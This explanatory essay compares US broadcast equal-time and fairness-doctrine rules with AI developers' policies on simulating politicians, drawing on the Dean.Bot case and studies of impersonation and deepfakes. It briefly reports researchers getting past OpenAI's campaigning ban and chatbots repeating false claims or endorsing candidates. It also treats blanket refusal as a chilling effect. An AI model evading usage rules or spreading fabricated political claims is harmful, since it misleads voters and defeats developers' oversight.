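# What Broadcast Impartiality Rules Teach About AI Simulations of Politicians

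## The two broadcast rules and the AI practice they are compared with

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can imitate the manner of almost any well-known person, including sitting politicians and candidates. Other AI tools can imitate a voice or a face. A user can ask a chatbot to argue as a particular senator, and a campaign can put a talking version of its candidate on a website. The companies that develop these systems have to decide whether to allow such simulations and whether to apply the same terms to every politician.

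American broadcasting faced a related problem for most of the twentieth century. A small number of station owners decided who could speak to a large audience, and a candidate they favoured gained an advantage that rivals could not easily make up. Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses stations, tried two remedies. Under the equal-time rule, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer the same opportunity to rivals for that office. The fairness doctrine, in force from 1949 to 1987, required stations to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views on them. The encyclopedia article *Equal Time Rule*, from Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), notes that people often confuse the two.

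Neither rule binds AI developers. The FCC (2022) explains in a fact sheet on political programming that the equal-time rule does not even cover streamed video, podcasts or social media. The broadcast record is still useful to developers because regulators, stations and candidates spent decades arguing over what fairness between politicians requires in practice.

### How the equal-time rule works

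Congress first wrote the duty into the Radio Act of 1927 and carried it over into the Communications Act of 1934 as Section 315. Under the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*, a licensee that permits a legally qualified candidate to use its station must "afford equal opportunities to all other such candidates for that office". The FCC has had to interpret nearly every term in that sentence.

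Suppose a local television station gives a candidate for the U.S. Senate ten free minutes to cook chili on its food show. The rule applies only if the guest is a legally qualified candidate, which under the FCC's criteria means someone who has publicly announced a run, meets the legal requirements for holding the office, and has qualified for a place on the ballot. A write-in candidate can also qualify by making a "substantial showing" of real campaigning, such as speeches, leaflets, a committee and a headquarters. Until the guest qualifies, the station has no obligations under the rule, even if the guest clearly plans to run.

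The chili segment must also be a "use" of the station. The FCC's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equal opportunities* (2010), defines a use as any appearance by a candidate, by voice or picture, outside the exempt kinds of news programme. The candidate does not have to mention the election or, it seems, agree to appear. A station that showed one of Ronald Reagan's old films while he was running owed time to his opponent. MTSU reports that the FCC narrowed the definition in 1991 to appearances that the candidate or the campaign had authorised, but the wording after a 1994 amendment has no such limit. *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, adds that in practice the appearance must be positive. A rival's attack advertisement does not count as a use by the person it attacks.

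After the show, the station records the free time in its political file, which anyone can inspect online. It does not have to notify the other candidates, so they have to notice the entry themselves and ask for equal time within one week of the first use. A rival who asks must be able to prove that both are legally qualified candidates for the same office.

If the request is valid, the station must offer comparable time and placement. The rule's popular name is a little misleading, because the rival has no right to an identical programme. In a notice to television stations, the FCC (2026) cites its earlier rulings that if one candidate gets free time, the others are entitled to the same amount free, in periods with a comparable potential audience. The station could therefore offer ten minutes on a different show, but not at four in the morning. If the first candidate bought the time, the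 rivals get only the right to buy the same amount, which is of little use to a candidate with no money.

When a candidate broadcasts under the rule, the station has "no power of censorship" over what the candidate says, so it cannot cut a false claim or a slur. Because the station has no right to edit these broadcasts, the Supreme Court held in 1959 that it is not liable for defamation in them.

The rule does not require a station to put any candidate on the air, so a station that keeps every candidate for an office off its entertainment programmes complies with it. The only limit on this is a separate provision for federal races, which requires stations to give or sell candidates "reasonable access", as the FCC's *Law of Political Broadcasting* (1980) explains. Congress added that requirement in the early 1970s. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1981, after the three big networks had refused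 to sell the Carter-Mondale campaign half an hour of prime time.

Two interviews in September 2026 show how these definitions determine whether the rule applies. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas appeared on the sports channel ESPN. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, found no violation because ESPN is a cable channel and Cruz was not on the ballot that year, Baertlein (2026) reports in *Republican senator's TV interview passes muster with FCC's Carr*. Days earlier, the agency had warned ABC, a broadcast network, about the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, who was running for Texas's other Senate seat. Kimmel released the interview on YouTube instead, where the rule does not apply. A viewer might see little difference between the two interviews, or between ABC and YouTube on the same television set.

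### The four news exemptions

The rule as Congress first wrote it had no exception for news. In 1959 the FCC decided that television news film of Chicago's mayor, who was up for re-election, entitled a perennial fringe candidate named Lar Daly to time of his own. Newsrooms could not work on those terms, and within months Congress amended Section 315. An appearance by a candidate no longer counts as a use if it falls within one of four kinds of "bona fide", or genuine, news programming:

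- a newscast;
- a news interview;
- a news documentary, provided the candidate's appearance is incidental to its subject;
- live, on-the-spot coverage of a news event, such as a party convention.

Congress left the FCC to decide exactly what these categories cover, and the agency's interpretation has changed over time. The FCC did not at first count televised debates as news events, so Congress had to suspend the rule for the presidential and vice-presidential nominees before the Kennedy-Nixon debates of 1960 could go ahead. In 1975 the FCC began to exempt debates, but at first only those sponsored by an outside group. It also broadened the interview exemption. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) describes how the exemption came to include *The Tonight Show* and Howard Stern's radio programme. This broad reading held until January 2026, when the FCC issued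 a notice in which it told stations not to presume that talk shows qualify.

With so many programmes exempt, the rule became, in MTSU's judgement, "more of a formality than a real burden". That description fits the decades when the FCC read the exemptions generously. How much the rule restricts broadcasters therefore depends less on the sentence Congress wrote in 1927 than on how the FCC reads the word "genuine".

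### The fairness doctrine and its offshoots

The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to present contrasting views on them. Later accounts tend to omit the duty to cover such issues, which meant that a station could not avoid controversy by airing only music and quiz shows. The issues did not have to concern elections. *Fairness Doctrine* (Ruane, 2011), a report for Congress, gives the construction of a nuclear plant and workers' rights as examples of issues that could qualify if they mattered to the station's community.

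The doctrine was looser than the equal-time rule and set no ratio of minutes. A station could answer a one-sided documentary with a panel discussion the following week, because the FCC looked at the station's programming as a whole rather than at each broadcast. The station also chose who would speak for the other side. An anti-nuclear campaigner could complain that the station had ignored the case against the plant, but could not demand to present that case personally.

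Two narrower rules, which the FCC codified in 1967, did give particular people a right to reply. The personal-attack rule applied when a station aired an attack on the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial issue. The station had a week to notify the target, supply a script, tape or summary, and offer a chance to respond. The political-editorial rule applied when the station itself endorsed or opposed a candidate. It then had 24 hours to notify the candidate it opposed, or the rivals of the one it endorsed, and offer them or their spokespeople time to answer. Both rules required the station to contact the people entitled to reply, whereas under the equal-time rule a rival candidate has to ask the station for time.

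| | Equal-time rule | Fairness doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A legally qualified candidate appears on a station outside exempt news | A controversial issue of public importance arises, or a station airs one side of it |
| Who benefits | Rival candidates for the same office | The audience; named people had a right of reply only under the two offshoot rules |
| Remedy | Comparable time and placement, on request, without censorship | Contrasting views somewhere in the schedule, from speakers the station picks |
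| Who judges | The station first, then the FCC if a rival complains | The station first, then the FCC if a listener or viewer complains |
| Present status | In force as a federal statute | The FCC dropped it in 1987; the offshoots ended in 2000 |

The last row of the table reflects the rules' different origins. The equal-time rule is an act of Congress, and only Congress or a court can remove it. The fairness doctrine began as FCC policy. For years it was unclear whether Congress had made it law in 1959, because the amendment that created the news exemptions also mentioned an obligation to allow "reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". In 1986 a federal appeals court, with Robert Bork and Antonin Scalia in the majority, held that the doctrine was not a binding statutory duty, which left the FCC free to abandon it. The phrase about conflicting views is still in the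 U.S. Code, but the FCC now says it does not require stations to provide all sides of controversial issues.

In order of date, the main events are these:

- 1927: Congress puts the equal-opportunities duty into the Radio Act.
- 1934: The Communications Act creates the FCC and re-enacts the duty as Section 315.
- 1949: The FCC sets out the fairness doctrine.
- 1959: Congress adds the four news exemptions to the equal-time rule.
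- 1967: The FCC writes the personal-attack and political-editorial rules.
- 1969: The Supreme Court upholds the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*.
- 1987: Congress passes a bill to make the doctrine law, and President Reagan vetoes it in June. The FCC abolishes the doctrine that August, on the ground, which the Federalist Society quotes, that it "actually inhibits" the coverage it was meant to encourage.
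- 2000: A federal appeals court orders the FCC to repeal the two offshoot rules, which had outlived the doctrine by thirteen years.

The FCC still enforces the equal-time rule, and according to MTSU, no broadcaster has mounted a serious court challenge to it.

### Three forms of AI simulation

A simulation here means AI output written or spoken as if by a particular real politician. A chatbot simulates a senator when it writes "I voted against that bill because...", but not when it summarises the senator's voting record. Simulations come in text, voice and video, and they reach people in different ways, which affects how much a developer can do about them.

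Role-play is a simulation that a model produces in a private conversation because the user asked for it. A student preparing for a mock debate might tell a general-purpose chatbot to answer questions as the state's governor would. The developer has considerable control over role-play, because it trains the model and writes the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can have the model decline the role, or accept it but break character if the user asks the governor to confess to a crime. It can also check whether the model plays a Republican governor as well as it plays a Democratic one. But the developer cannot easily follow the text once it leaves the conversation. The student knows that a machine wrote the governor's answers, but someone who later sees them pasted into a social media post may not.

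A persona bot is a chatbot built to speak as one politician and offered to the public. A civics website, for example, might let visitors question a simulated senator. The builder is usually a campaign, a publisher or a small software firm that rents access to a developer's model. It picks the politician, writes the instructions and supplies the speeches that the bot draws on. The developer can require a visible label or the politician's consent as a term of the rental, and it can close a customer's account if it finds out that the customer is ignoring those terms. But from the traffic alone, it may not be able to tell whether the senator approved the page, or whether the website presents the bot as a teaching aid or as the senator's own voice. If a developer has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download them and there is no account to close.

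A clone is synthetic audio or video that reproduces a politician's voice or face. A comedian might use one to have the president order a pizza in a sketch. A mayor's office might use one to deliver the mayor's real announcement in a language the mayor does not speak. Someone else could use the same tool to make a candidate appear to withdraw from the race on the eve of the vote. The developer has the most control when the clone is being made. It can demand proof that the person has consented, block well-known voices and faces, or embed a hidden mark that lets others identify the file as synthetic. After the user downloads the file, the developer has almost no control over where it is shared or how it is captioned.

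The forms can combine. A persona bot may answer in a cloned voice, for example, and the voice tool and the language model may then come from different companies with different rules.

### What broadcasting asks of AI

Broadcasters and regulators struggled over three matters that return with each of these forms, though not always in the same shape.

One goal is equal treatment. In broadcasting, this could be measured partly by minutes of airtime and the size of the likely audience, but the FCC still had to keep deciding who counted as a rival and which programmes the rule covered. A chatbot has no limited airtime to divide, because it can play one candidate for one user and the opponent for another at the same time. For a developer, equal treatment therefore has to mean giving comparable politicians the same permissions, the same limits and the same quality of work. The fairness doctrine suggests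 a different goal, balance, which means that the content itself includes contrasting views, whoever is speaking. A model that plays every senator with equal skill can treat them all equally and still give only one senator's side of the argument in each response.

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences of a rule or a complaint. A station manager who worries that six minor candidates will request airtime can book a chef instead of a senator. Similarly, a developer that worries about accusations of bias can have its models refuse to speak as any politician. This treats all politicians alike, but it also prevents students from using the models to practice debates and comedians from using them for sketches.

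In broadcasting, the station first judged what was fair and a federal agency reviewed its decision, so disputes about political fairness ended up before commissioners appointed by presidents. Today, an AI developer that promises even-handedness writes the standard, runs the tests and rules on complaints itself. A user who thinks a model mocks one party's leaders more readily than the other's has no equivalent of a station's political file to inspect, and has seen only one side of a private conversation that no rival could have noticed.

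## What AI developers' rules say about simulating politicians

AI developers set out their rules in two kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the company's products, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. Guidance on model behaviour describes how the model should respond to requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its guidance the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws this distinction between the Spec and the company's usage policies.

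A student who asks a chatbot to play the state's governor will mostly notice the model guidance, but a firm that puts a simulated governor on a public website must also follow the usage policy. The documents can also treat the same text differently. The model guidance can allow a model to write a campaign speech that the usage policy bars the user from sending to a million voters.

### Dean.Bot and the rules of early 2024

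On 15 January 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced its rules for that year's elections. Builders could not create chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, because, it said, people want to know whether they are dealing with a real person. It also barred applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how well its tools could tailor persuasion to individuals.

The first public test of the rules came within days. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had started a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support Dean Phillips, a US congressman who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with the candidate. The group hired Delphi, a Miami start-up that makes bots that imitate influencers and celebrities.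 Delphi used OpenAI's technology to build Dean.Bot, which let voters question a simulated Phillips. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*, the bot carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, and voters had to agree before using it.

After the *Washington Post* published an article with a link to the bot, OpenAI closed Delphi's account. AFP's *OpenAI bans bot impersonating US presidential candidate* (2024) quotes the company as saying that the developer had knowingly broken rules against "political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". The *Post* described this as the first time OpenAI had acted against a misuse of its tools in a political campaign. OpenAI closed the account even though one of the super PAC's leaders had worked for its chief executive, Sam Altman.

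Delphi apologised, refunded the super PAC and barred political organisations from its platform. Its co-founder, Dara Ladjevardian, said the firm had not understood that a super PAC may not seek permission from the candidate it supports.

That remark points to a problem with using consent as a test. Dean.Bot was friendly to Phillips and honestly labelled, but he had not agreed to it, and OpenAI did not accept his supporters' goodwill as a substitute. Campaign law restricted coordination between Phillips and the people most eager to build the bot. Even if he had commissioned it himself, OpenAI could have removed it under its separate ban on campaigning.

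The case also shows that the rule could do little on its own. OpenAI acted after a newspaper found the bot, and Krisiloff told the *Post* that Delphi had replaced ChatGPT with open-source models, which OpenAI does not control. Soon after OpenAI announced the campaigning rule, researchers at the Mozilla Foundation tested it and produced personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

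### Anthropic's move from a campaign ban to a deception test

Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) appeared a month after Dean.Bot and set a stricter rule on consent. It barred candidates from using Claude to build chatbots "that can pretend to be them", so even a candidate's own consent did not make such a bot acceptable. Anthropic justified the rule as caution about a technology that was still new.

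Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, prohibited anyone from using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position. Taken literally, this broad wording would cover a student's essay in favour of a local ballot measure. A different section barred impersonation that misled people "without consent or legal right", so permission could excuse some impersonations, but not one made by a campaign. In October, Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) listed a further safeguard: Claude could not generate images, audio or video. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that Anthropic still offers no models that do. Clones therefore concern Anthropic mainly when someone feeds a script written by Claude into another company's voice tool.

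The broad ban lasted until September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found it an obstacle to legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with a ban on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. By April 2026, Anthropic counted creating campaign content, which its rules had prohibited two years earlier, among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026).

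Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. Its section on elections bars users from producing material or running accounts that people could mistake for those of a real candidate or a candidate's representative. The same clause protects officials, election authorities, campaigns and news outlets. It covers fabricated statements and endorsements, and undisclosed synthetic media. The section no longer mentions voter targeting, which the 2025 announcement singled out.

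The disinformation section of Anthropic's rules bars users from impersonating real people to mislead an audience about who is speaking, but it exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The elections section does not repeat this exemption, so a strict reader could argue that a parody of a candidate has less protection than a parody of a film star. The gap probably matters little, since a clearly labelled parody does not falsely appear to come from the candidate.

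The old phrase about consent has disappeared, and the test is now whether the audience would be misled. A campaign can apparently build a bot of its own candidate if, as all consumer-facing chatbots must, the bot tells visitors in the interface or at the start of each session that they are talking to an AI. A critic can apparently build one too, without the politician's agreement.

Dean.Bot would be a harder case under this text than its disclaimer suggests. Visitors can know that they are talking to a machine and still assume that the candidate's campaign put it there. A bot built by supporters would need to make clear both that it is a machine and who is responsible for its words.

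### OpenAI's narrower definition of campaigning

OpenAI has also relaxed its rules, but by redefining a word. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibit "political campaigning" and "impersonation" without defining either. A copy from November 2025 has the same entries. In June 2026 Bernard pointed out that this flat ban did not match the company's election statement, in which it objected only to campaign messages at scale.

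OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* reconciles the two. It defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may therefore ask ChatGPT to draft a speech in their own style, because a person will deliver it. But the campaign may not have ChatGPT turn that speech into separate emails for different groups of voters, even if an employee reads each one before it goes out.

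Persona bots are prohibited because the page bans "public-facing campaign chatbots" that interact with voters, donors, supporters or the media. The ban applies to every user, not only to official campaigns, so Dean.Bot would still break OpenAI's rules in late 2026, and an authorised version would too. OpenAI says its limits on campaign use are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

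It is less clear whether OpenAI's policy allows a civics website to simulate a senator. If the bot explains the senator's record without urging anyone to vote, it is probably not campaigning. It might still count as impersonation, which the policy lists beside deceit, fraud, scams and spam. That list suggests that OpenAI means deceptive impersonation, but in January 2024 it applied the word to a bot with a disclaimer.

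OpenAI's earlier practice was to refuse requests for clones of politicians. It estimates that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 election. Its current usage policy is narrower and bars the use of a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, only when the person hasn't consented and the use "could confuse authenticity". A mayor can therefore agree to have an announcement translated and delivered in a cloned voice. An obvious caricature of a president should also be allowed, even without consent, because nobody would mistake it for a recording. However, the policy has no express exemption for satire, so a comedian whose imitation is very good has less protection under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's.

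According to the October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), when a user asks for a picture of election interference or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of refusing. OpenAI aims to leave room for social commentary without producing something that looks like documentary evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private role-play | No specific ban; the user may not mislead others with the result | Permitted; the model should play the part without adding balance |
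| A candidate's own persona bot | Apparently permitted, with a notice that it is an AI | Forbidden if it campaigns |
| Someone else's persona bot | Apparently permitted if it does not seem to come from the politician | Forbidden if it campaigns; otherwise uncertain |
| Clones | Claude produces no audio or video; users may not pass off synthetic media as real | Forbidden without consent if people could take them for real |
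| Satire | Exempt if clearly disclosed, in the disinformation section | No express exemption in the usage policy |
| Special rules for candidates | A clause on false attribution to candidates, officials and campaigns | Limits on scaled messages for or against candidates |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a wholly separate set of rules for candidates. Anthropic's clause protects officials even if they are not running for office, whereas the equal-time rule applies only once someone becomes a legally qualified candidate. OpenAI's likeness rule covers private citizens as well as senators, and its extra restrictions depend on whether a message supports or opposes someone in an election.

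### Guidance on how the model should play a part

The role-play entry for OpenAI in the table comes from the Model Spec. By default, ChatGPT should discuss politics from an objective point of view, but the October 2025 version of the Spec makes an exception for role-play and creative work, where the model should comply without imposing that objectivity (OpenAI, 2025). The student's simulated governor can therefore defend the governor's budget without giving the opposition's case. OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as relationships with teenagers and false premises.

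Several other parts of the Spec affect what a simulated politician may do:

- Persuasion: the model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits one neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. This limit applies whichever politician or party benefits, and users cannot switch it off.
- Voice: when the model speaks aloud, it should use only the preset voice that the user or builder selected. It can vary its tone and pace, but it should not reproduce the governor's actual voice.
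- Satire: in one of the Spec's examples, a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model should supply them, because the user does not expect them to be true.

The Spec also lets firms that build on the model give it a one-sided point of view. In OpenAI's example, a firm instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the instruction. A persona bot is meant to be one-sided, and a visitor who knows which politician it represents has some warning. But the builder can also make a simulated senator more extreme than the real one, which visitors would find much harder to detect.

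These rules describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for models up to three months ahead of those in use, and it acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow it. A chatbot's refusal to play a governor may therefore result from a fault in training rather than a rule.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Anthropic says it rewards responses that reflect this principle during training and repeats the principle in the standing instructions for every conversation on its own website, Claude.ai. A persona bot on another firm's site runs on that firm's instructions, so it has the same training but lacks Anthropic's standing instructions.

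### Google, Meta, xAI and ElevenLabs

Other large developers had published much less on the subject when Bernard compared their election plans in June 2026. On its elections page, Google cited its rules against deceptive advertising and manipulated media, along with YouTube's own rules, but did not explain what stops people from making deceptive content with Gemini or its image and video generators. The company relies more on detection. It puts a hidden watermark on what its models generate, and it has opened YouTube's likeness-detection tool to politicians. The tool helps politicians find a clone after someone has posted it, but, as with a station's political file, the person affected has to go looking.

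Meta's election statement dealt with labels on AI-generated advertisements and posts on its social networks. It did not describe safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI, or its Llama models. Llama's terms prohibit creating or promoting disinformation. That ban would cover a fake withdrawal speech, but it does not settle whether an honest simulation of a senator needs the senator's consent. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, had no clear election policies, and Bernard cites a *San Francisco Standard* report that its model would readily endorse candidates.

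ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, is smaller than any of these companies but did have policies specifically on elections, along with some technical guardrails. This may be because voice companies face the problem of clones most directly, while text chatbot companies can more easily treat impersonation as a side issue.

### Equal treatment in the rules

The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no promise to treat comparable politicians equally. Their prohibitions are general, so on paper the same ones apply to a Republican and a Democrat. This is a limited form of equal treatment, and it can fail in ways that the wording would not reveal.

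Exceptions are one weak point in these rules. OpenAI reserves the right to exempt particular partners from some restrictions, case by case. Its example is national security work, but if it exempted one campaign, the policy would not require it to offer a rival the same terms. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, which could conceivably include an incumbent governor's office but not a challenger's campaign. A broadcaster that gave one candidate free time would at least have to record it in a public file.

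Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reports that candidates, especially Republicans, were using AI in their campaigns. If that pattern holds, a uniform ban on campaign chatbots would also restrict Republicans more than Democrats, even if the developer enforced it perfectly.

A usage policy can permit someone to simulate two senators without ensuring that the model plays both equally well, so the quality of the simulation is a matter for the model guidance. The closest provision in OpenAI's Model Spec is a fairness rule that the model should apply the same standards across similar situations. OpenAI gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who submit identical proofs and should receive identical marks. Two senators are never identical, and the rule gives no method for deciding whether an unflattering portrayal reflects the senator or the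 model. Anthropic's principle is about viewpoints, so Claude could explain both parties' tax policies with equal care and still play one party's leader as a statesman and the other's as a buffoon.

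## Refuse every politician, or forbid only deception

Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules fall between two simpler policies. One would have models refuse to speak as any real politician, either always or in the weeks before an election. The other would let them speak as anyone and forbid only simulations that mislead people.

### The case for refusing everyone

Companies that have turned away all politicians, as Anthropic and Delphi, which made Dean.Bot, did in 2024, have usually done so as a precaution. But the principled case for refusal starts with consent. When a senator answers a question, voters and colleagues can hold her to the answer, so she chooses her words carefully or avoids the question. A simulation answers for her, which takes away her choice of whether to speak, even if it is friendly and accurate.

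People can also share the words outside the conversation, where readers may not know that a machine wrote them. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, warned that "threat actors can easily use LLMs to pollute public information spheres" with invented statements that people take for real. They called for content moderation and did not propose that models refuse. Refusal would, however, stop a developer's own model from producing such statements.

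On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting in the midterms began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. As far as that account shows, the video did not impersonate Talarico, but an invented quotation could spread in the same way. A chatbot that repeated the quotation would leave out whatever had made the original look suspicious.

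Finally, a uniform refusal to simulate politicians is easy to apply. The developer does not have to decide whether a sketch is satire or whether a campaign approved a bot, and no party can complain that the model plays its leader badly.

These arguments do not all lead to the same rule. If the objection is that a politician has not consented, a politician who has consented should be free to offer a bot. To justify refusing her too, a developer must also argue that it cannot reliably verify consent, or that even an authorised simulation is too easy to misuse.

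### How convincing simulated politicians are

Herbold and colleagues based their warning on an experiment with *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which panellists answer audience questions. They took 520 answers from episodes in 2020 and 2021. For each, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated real and generated answers on five-point scales, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

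Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the generated answers as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real ones. The gap in authenticity was 0.66 as measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The gaps in coherence and relevance were about 1.2. When participants saw both answers side by side, the generated answers' lead in authenticity shrank to 0.22. Participants gave lower ratings when the researchers put a real answer under the name of a different, randomly chosen panellist, which shows that they were not simply accepting everything.

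The result surprised Steffen Herbold, who told 404 Media that authenticity is "supposedly hard to fake". The comparison somewhat favours the model, because participants read its finished prose beside transcripts of panellists speaking live on national television. Only half of the panellists were politicians; the others included journalists, business people and doctors. However, GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and it had only a paragraph of biography to work from.

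The journal version of the study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to the argument about consent. It examined 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had judged different in content. In 13 of them, the model took a different stance from the panellist, which suggests that it did so in about 13% of all the answers. In another 14, the panellist had dodged the question and the model answered it. Participants' ratings of authenticity were almost unrelated to whether the content matched. A reader therefore cannot infer a politician's views from an answer that sounds like her.

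An answer can sound genuine without changing anyone's mind, and the evidence from experiments on persuasion is more mixed. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 632 Americans watched either a real or a synthetic video about a fictional ballot measure on housing. Both shifted opinions by similar amounts, and only 16.4% of those who saw a synthetic video identified it as one. But the experiment measured only the size of each shift, not its direction, so a viewer who moved away from the video's position counted the same as one who moved toward it. The speaker was also not a known politician.

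Experiments have found that deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, can harm views of a politician even when people doubt them. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. One clip showed a clone of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters at the US Capitol, and another showed a clone of the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found both much less believable than genuine clips, yet rated the politicians lower afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters and had mostly faded by the end of the week. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, likewise found that a deepfake with low credibility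 harmed views of the politician in it.

It is less clear that the simulation itself makes such material dangerous. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes research in which deepfakes misled people, but not clearly more than false claims in plain text did. A chatbot can also persuade people without pretending to be anyone. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* covers an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked with a bot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional video advertisements in the two previous elections. A developer could refuse every impersonation without reducing this kind of influence.

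### The case for forbidding only deception

People who would permit simulations can point to uses that mislead nobody. Candidates commonly prepare for a debate by having an aide play the opponent. A first-time school board candidate may have no aides, but can ask a chatbot to play that role. A teacher can have a class question two simulated senators about the same bill, then check the answers against the real senators' voting records. The class would need to check because GPT-4 Turbo changed speakers' stances so often.

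Researchers also simulate politicians. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes an attempt to predict individual members' votes by having models adopt their personas. The models leaned towards the centre-left, and extra information about a member helped to steer them. Researchers would have found this lean harder to detect without such simulations.

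The strongest argument against requiring consent is that it would suppress satire and criticism. Politicians would approve the flattering bots and block the mocking ones, so a consent rule would give the most protection to the people citizens most need to be able to criticise. Much of what people already make is satire or criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* analyses a database of incidents that Purdue University compiled and concludes that most political deepfakes "do not intend to mislead viewers". Some are absurd jokes, some promote a cause, and many try to make a candidate look good. However, a database of known deepfakes will tend to miss those that fooled everyone, and a count of clips does not show how many people each one reached.

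The history of broadcasting supplies a different argument, about who gets to interpret a rule. In *The Sordid History of the Fairness Doctrine*, Paul Matzko (2021), a historian then at the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the doctrine "primarily a tool wielded by established political interests to suppress unwelcome speech". He argues that words such as "fairness" and "the public interest" have no fixed meaning, so whoever controls the regulator can decide what they mean.

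*Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) illustrates this with Bob Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher with a popular radio station. His broadcasts helped drive the district attorney and the city prosecutor from office over a fraud scandal. When his licence came up for renewal, the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, had to decide whether his station served the public interest. It let Lloyd Nix, the ousted city prosecutor, present the case against him. The commission's examiner recommended renewal, but the commissioners overruled him and took Shuler off the air. Among his offences, they listed inspiring "political distrust and civic discord", though exposing corruption tends to cause both.

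Samples and Matzko see the same danger in a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2019. Every two years, large internet platforms would have had to convince four of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission that they moderated content neutrally, or lose their legal protection from lawsuits over what users post. Any two commissioners could therefore have threatened a platform with ruin, and they would have had little guidance on what "neutral" meant.

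This is a good argument against a law that tells developers to simulate politicians "neutrally", but a weaker one for the deception rule. Refusing every politician is also a clear rule, and it leaves a hostile official less to interpret. "Deception" is less precise than supporters of the deception rule might like. *Obama Is Wrong about the Fairness Doctrine* (Matzko, 2022) itself describes "disinformation", like "neutrality", as a slippery term that invites abuse. If "misleading" includes an unflattering or exaggerated portrayal, every satirist is at risk. The deception rule avoids this problem only if it covers a narrow set of facts, such as who is speaking, who made the clip and whether the event took place.

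### Who loses from a uniform refusal

Refusing to simulate any politician would hurt little-known politicians more than established ones. An incumbent governor has a press office and reporters who turn up when she speaks. A little-known challenger has neither, and a bot that answers voters' questions all day is a cheap substitute.

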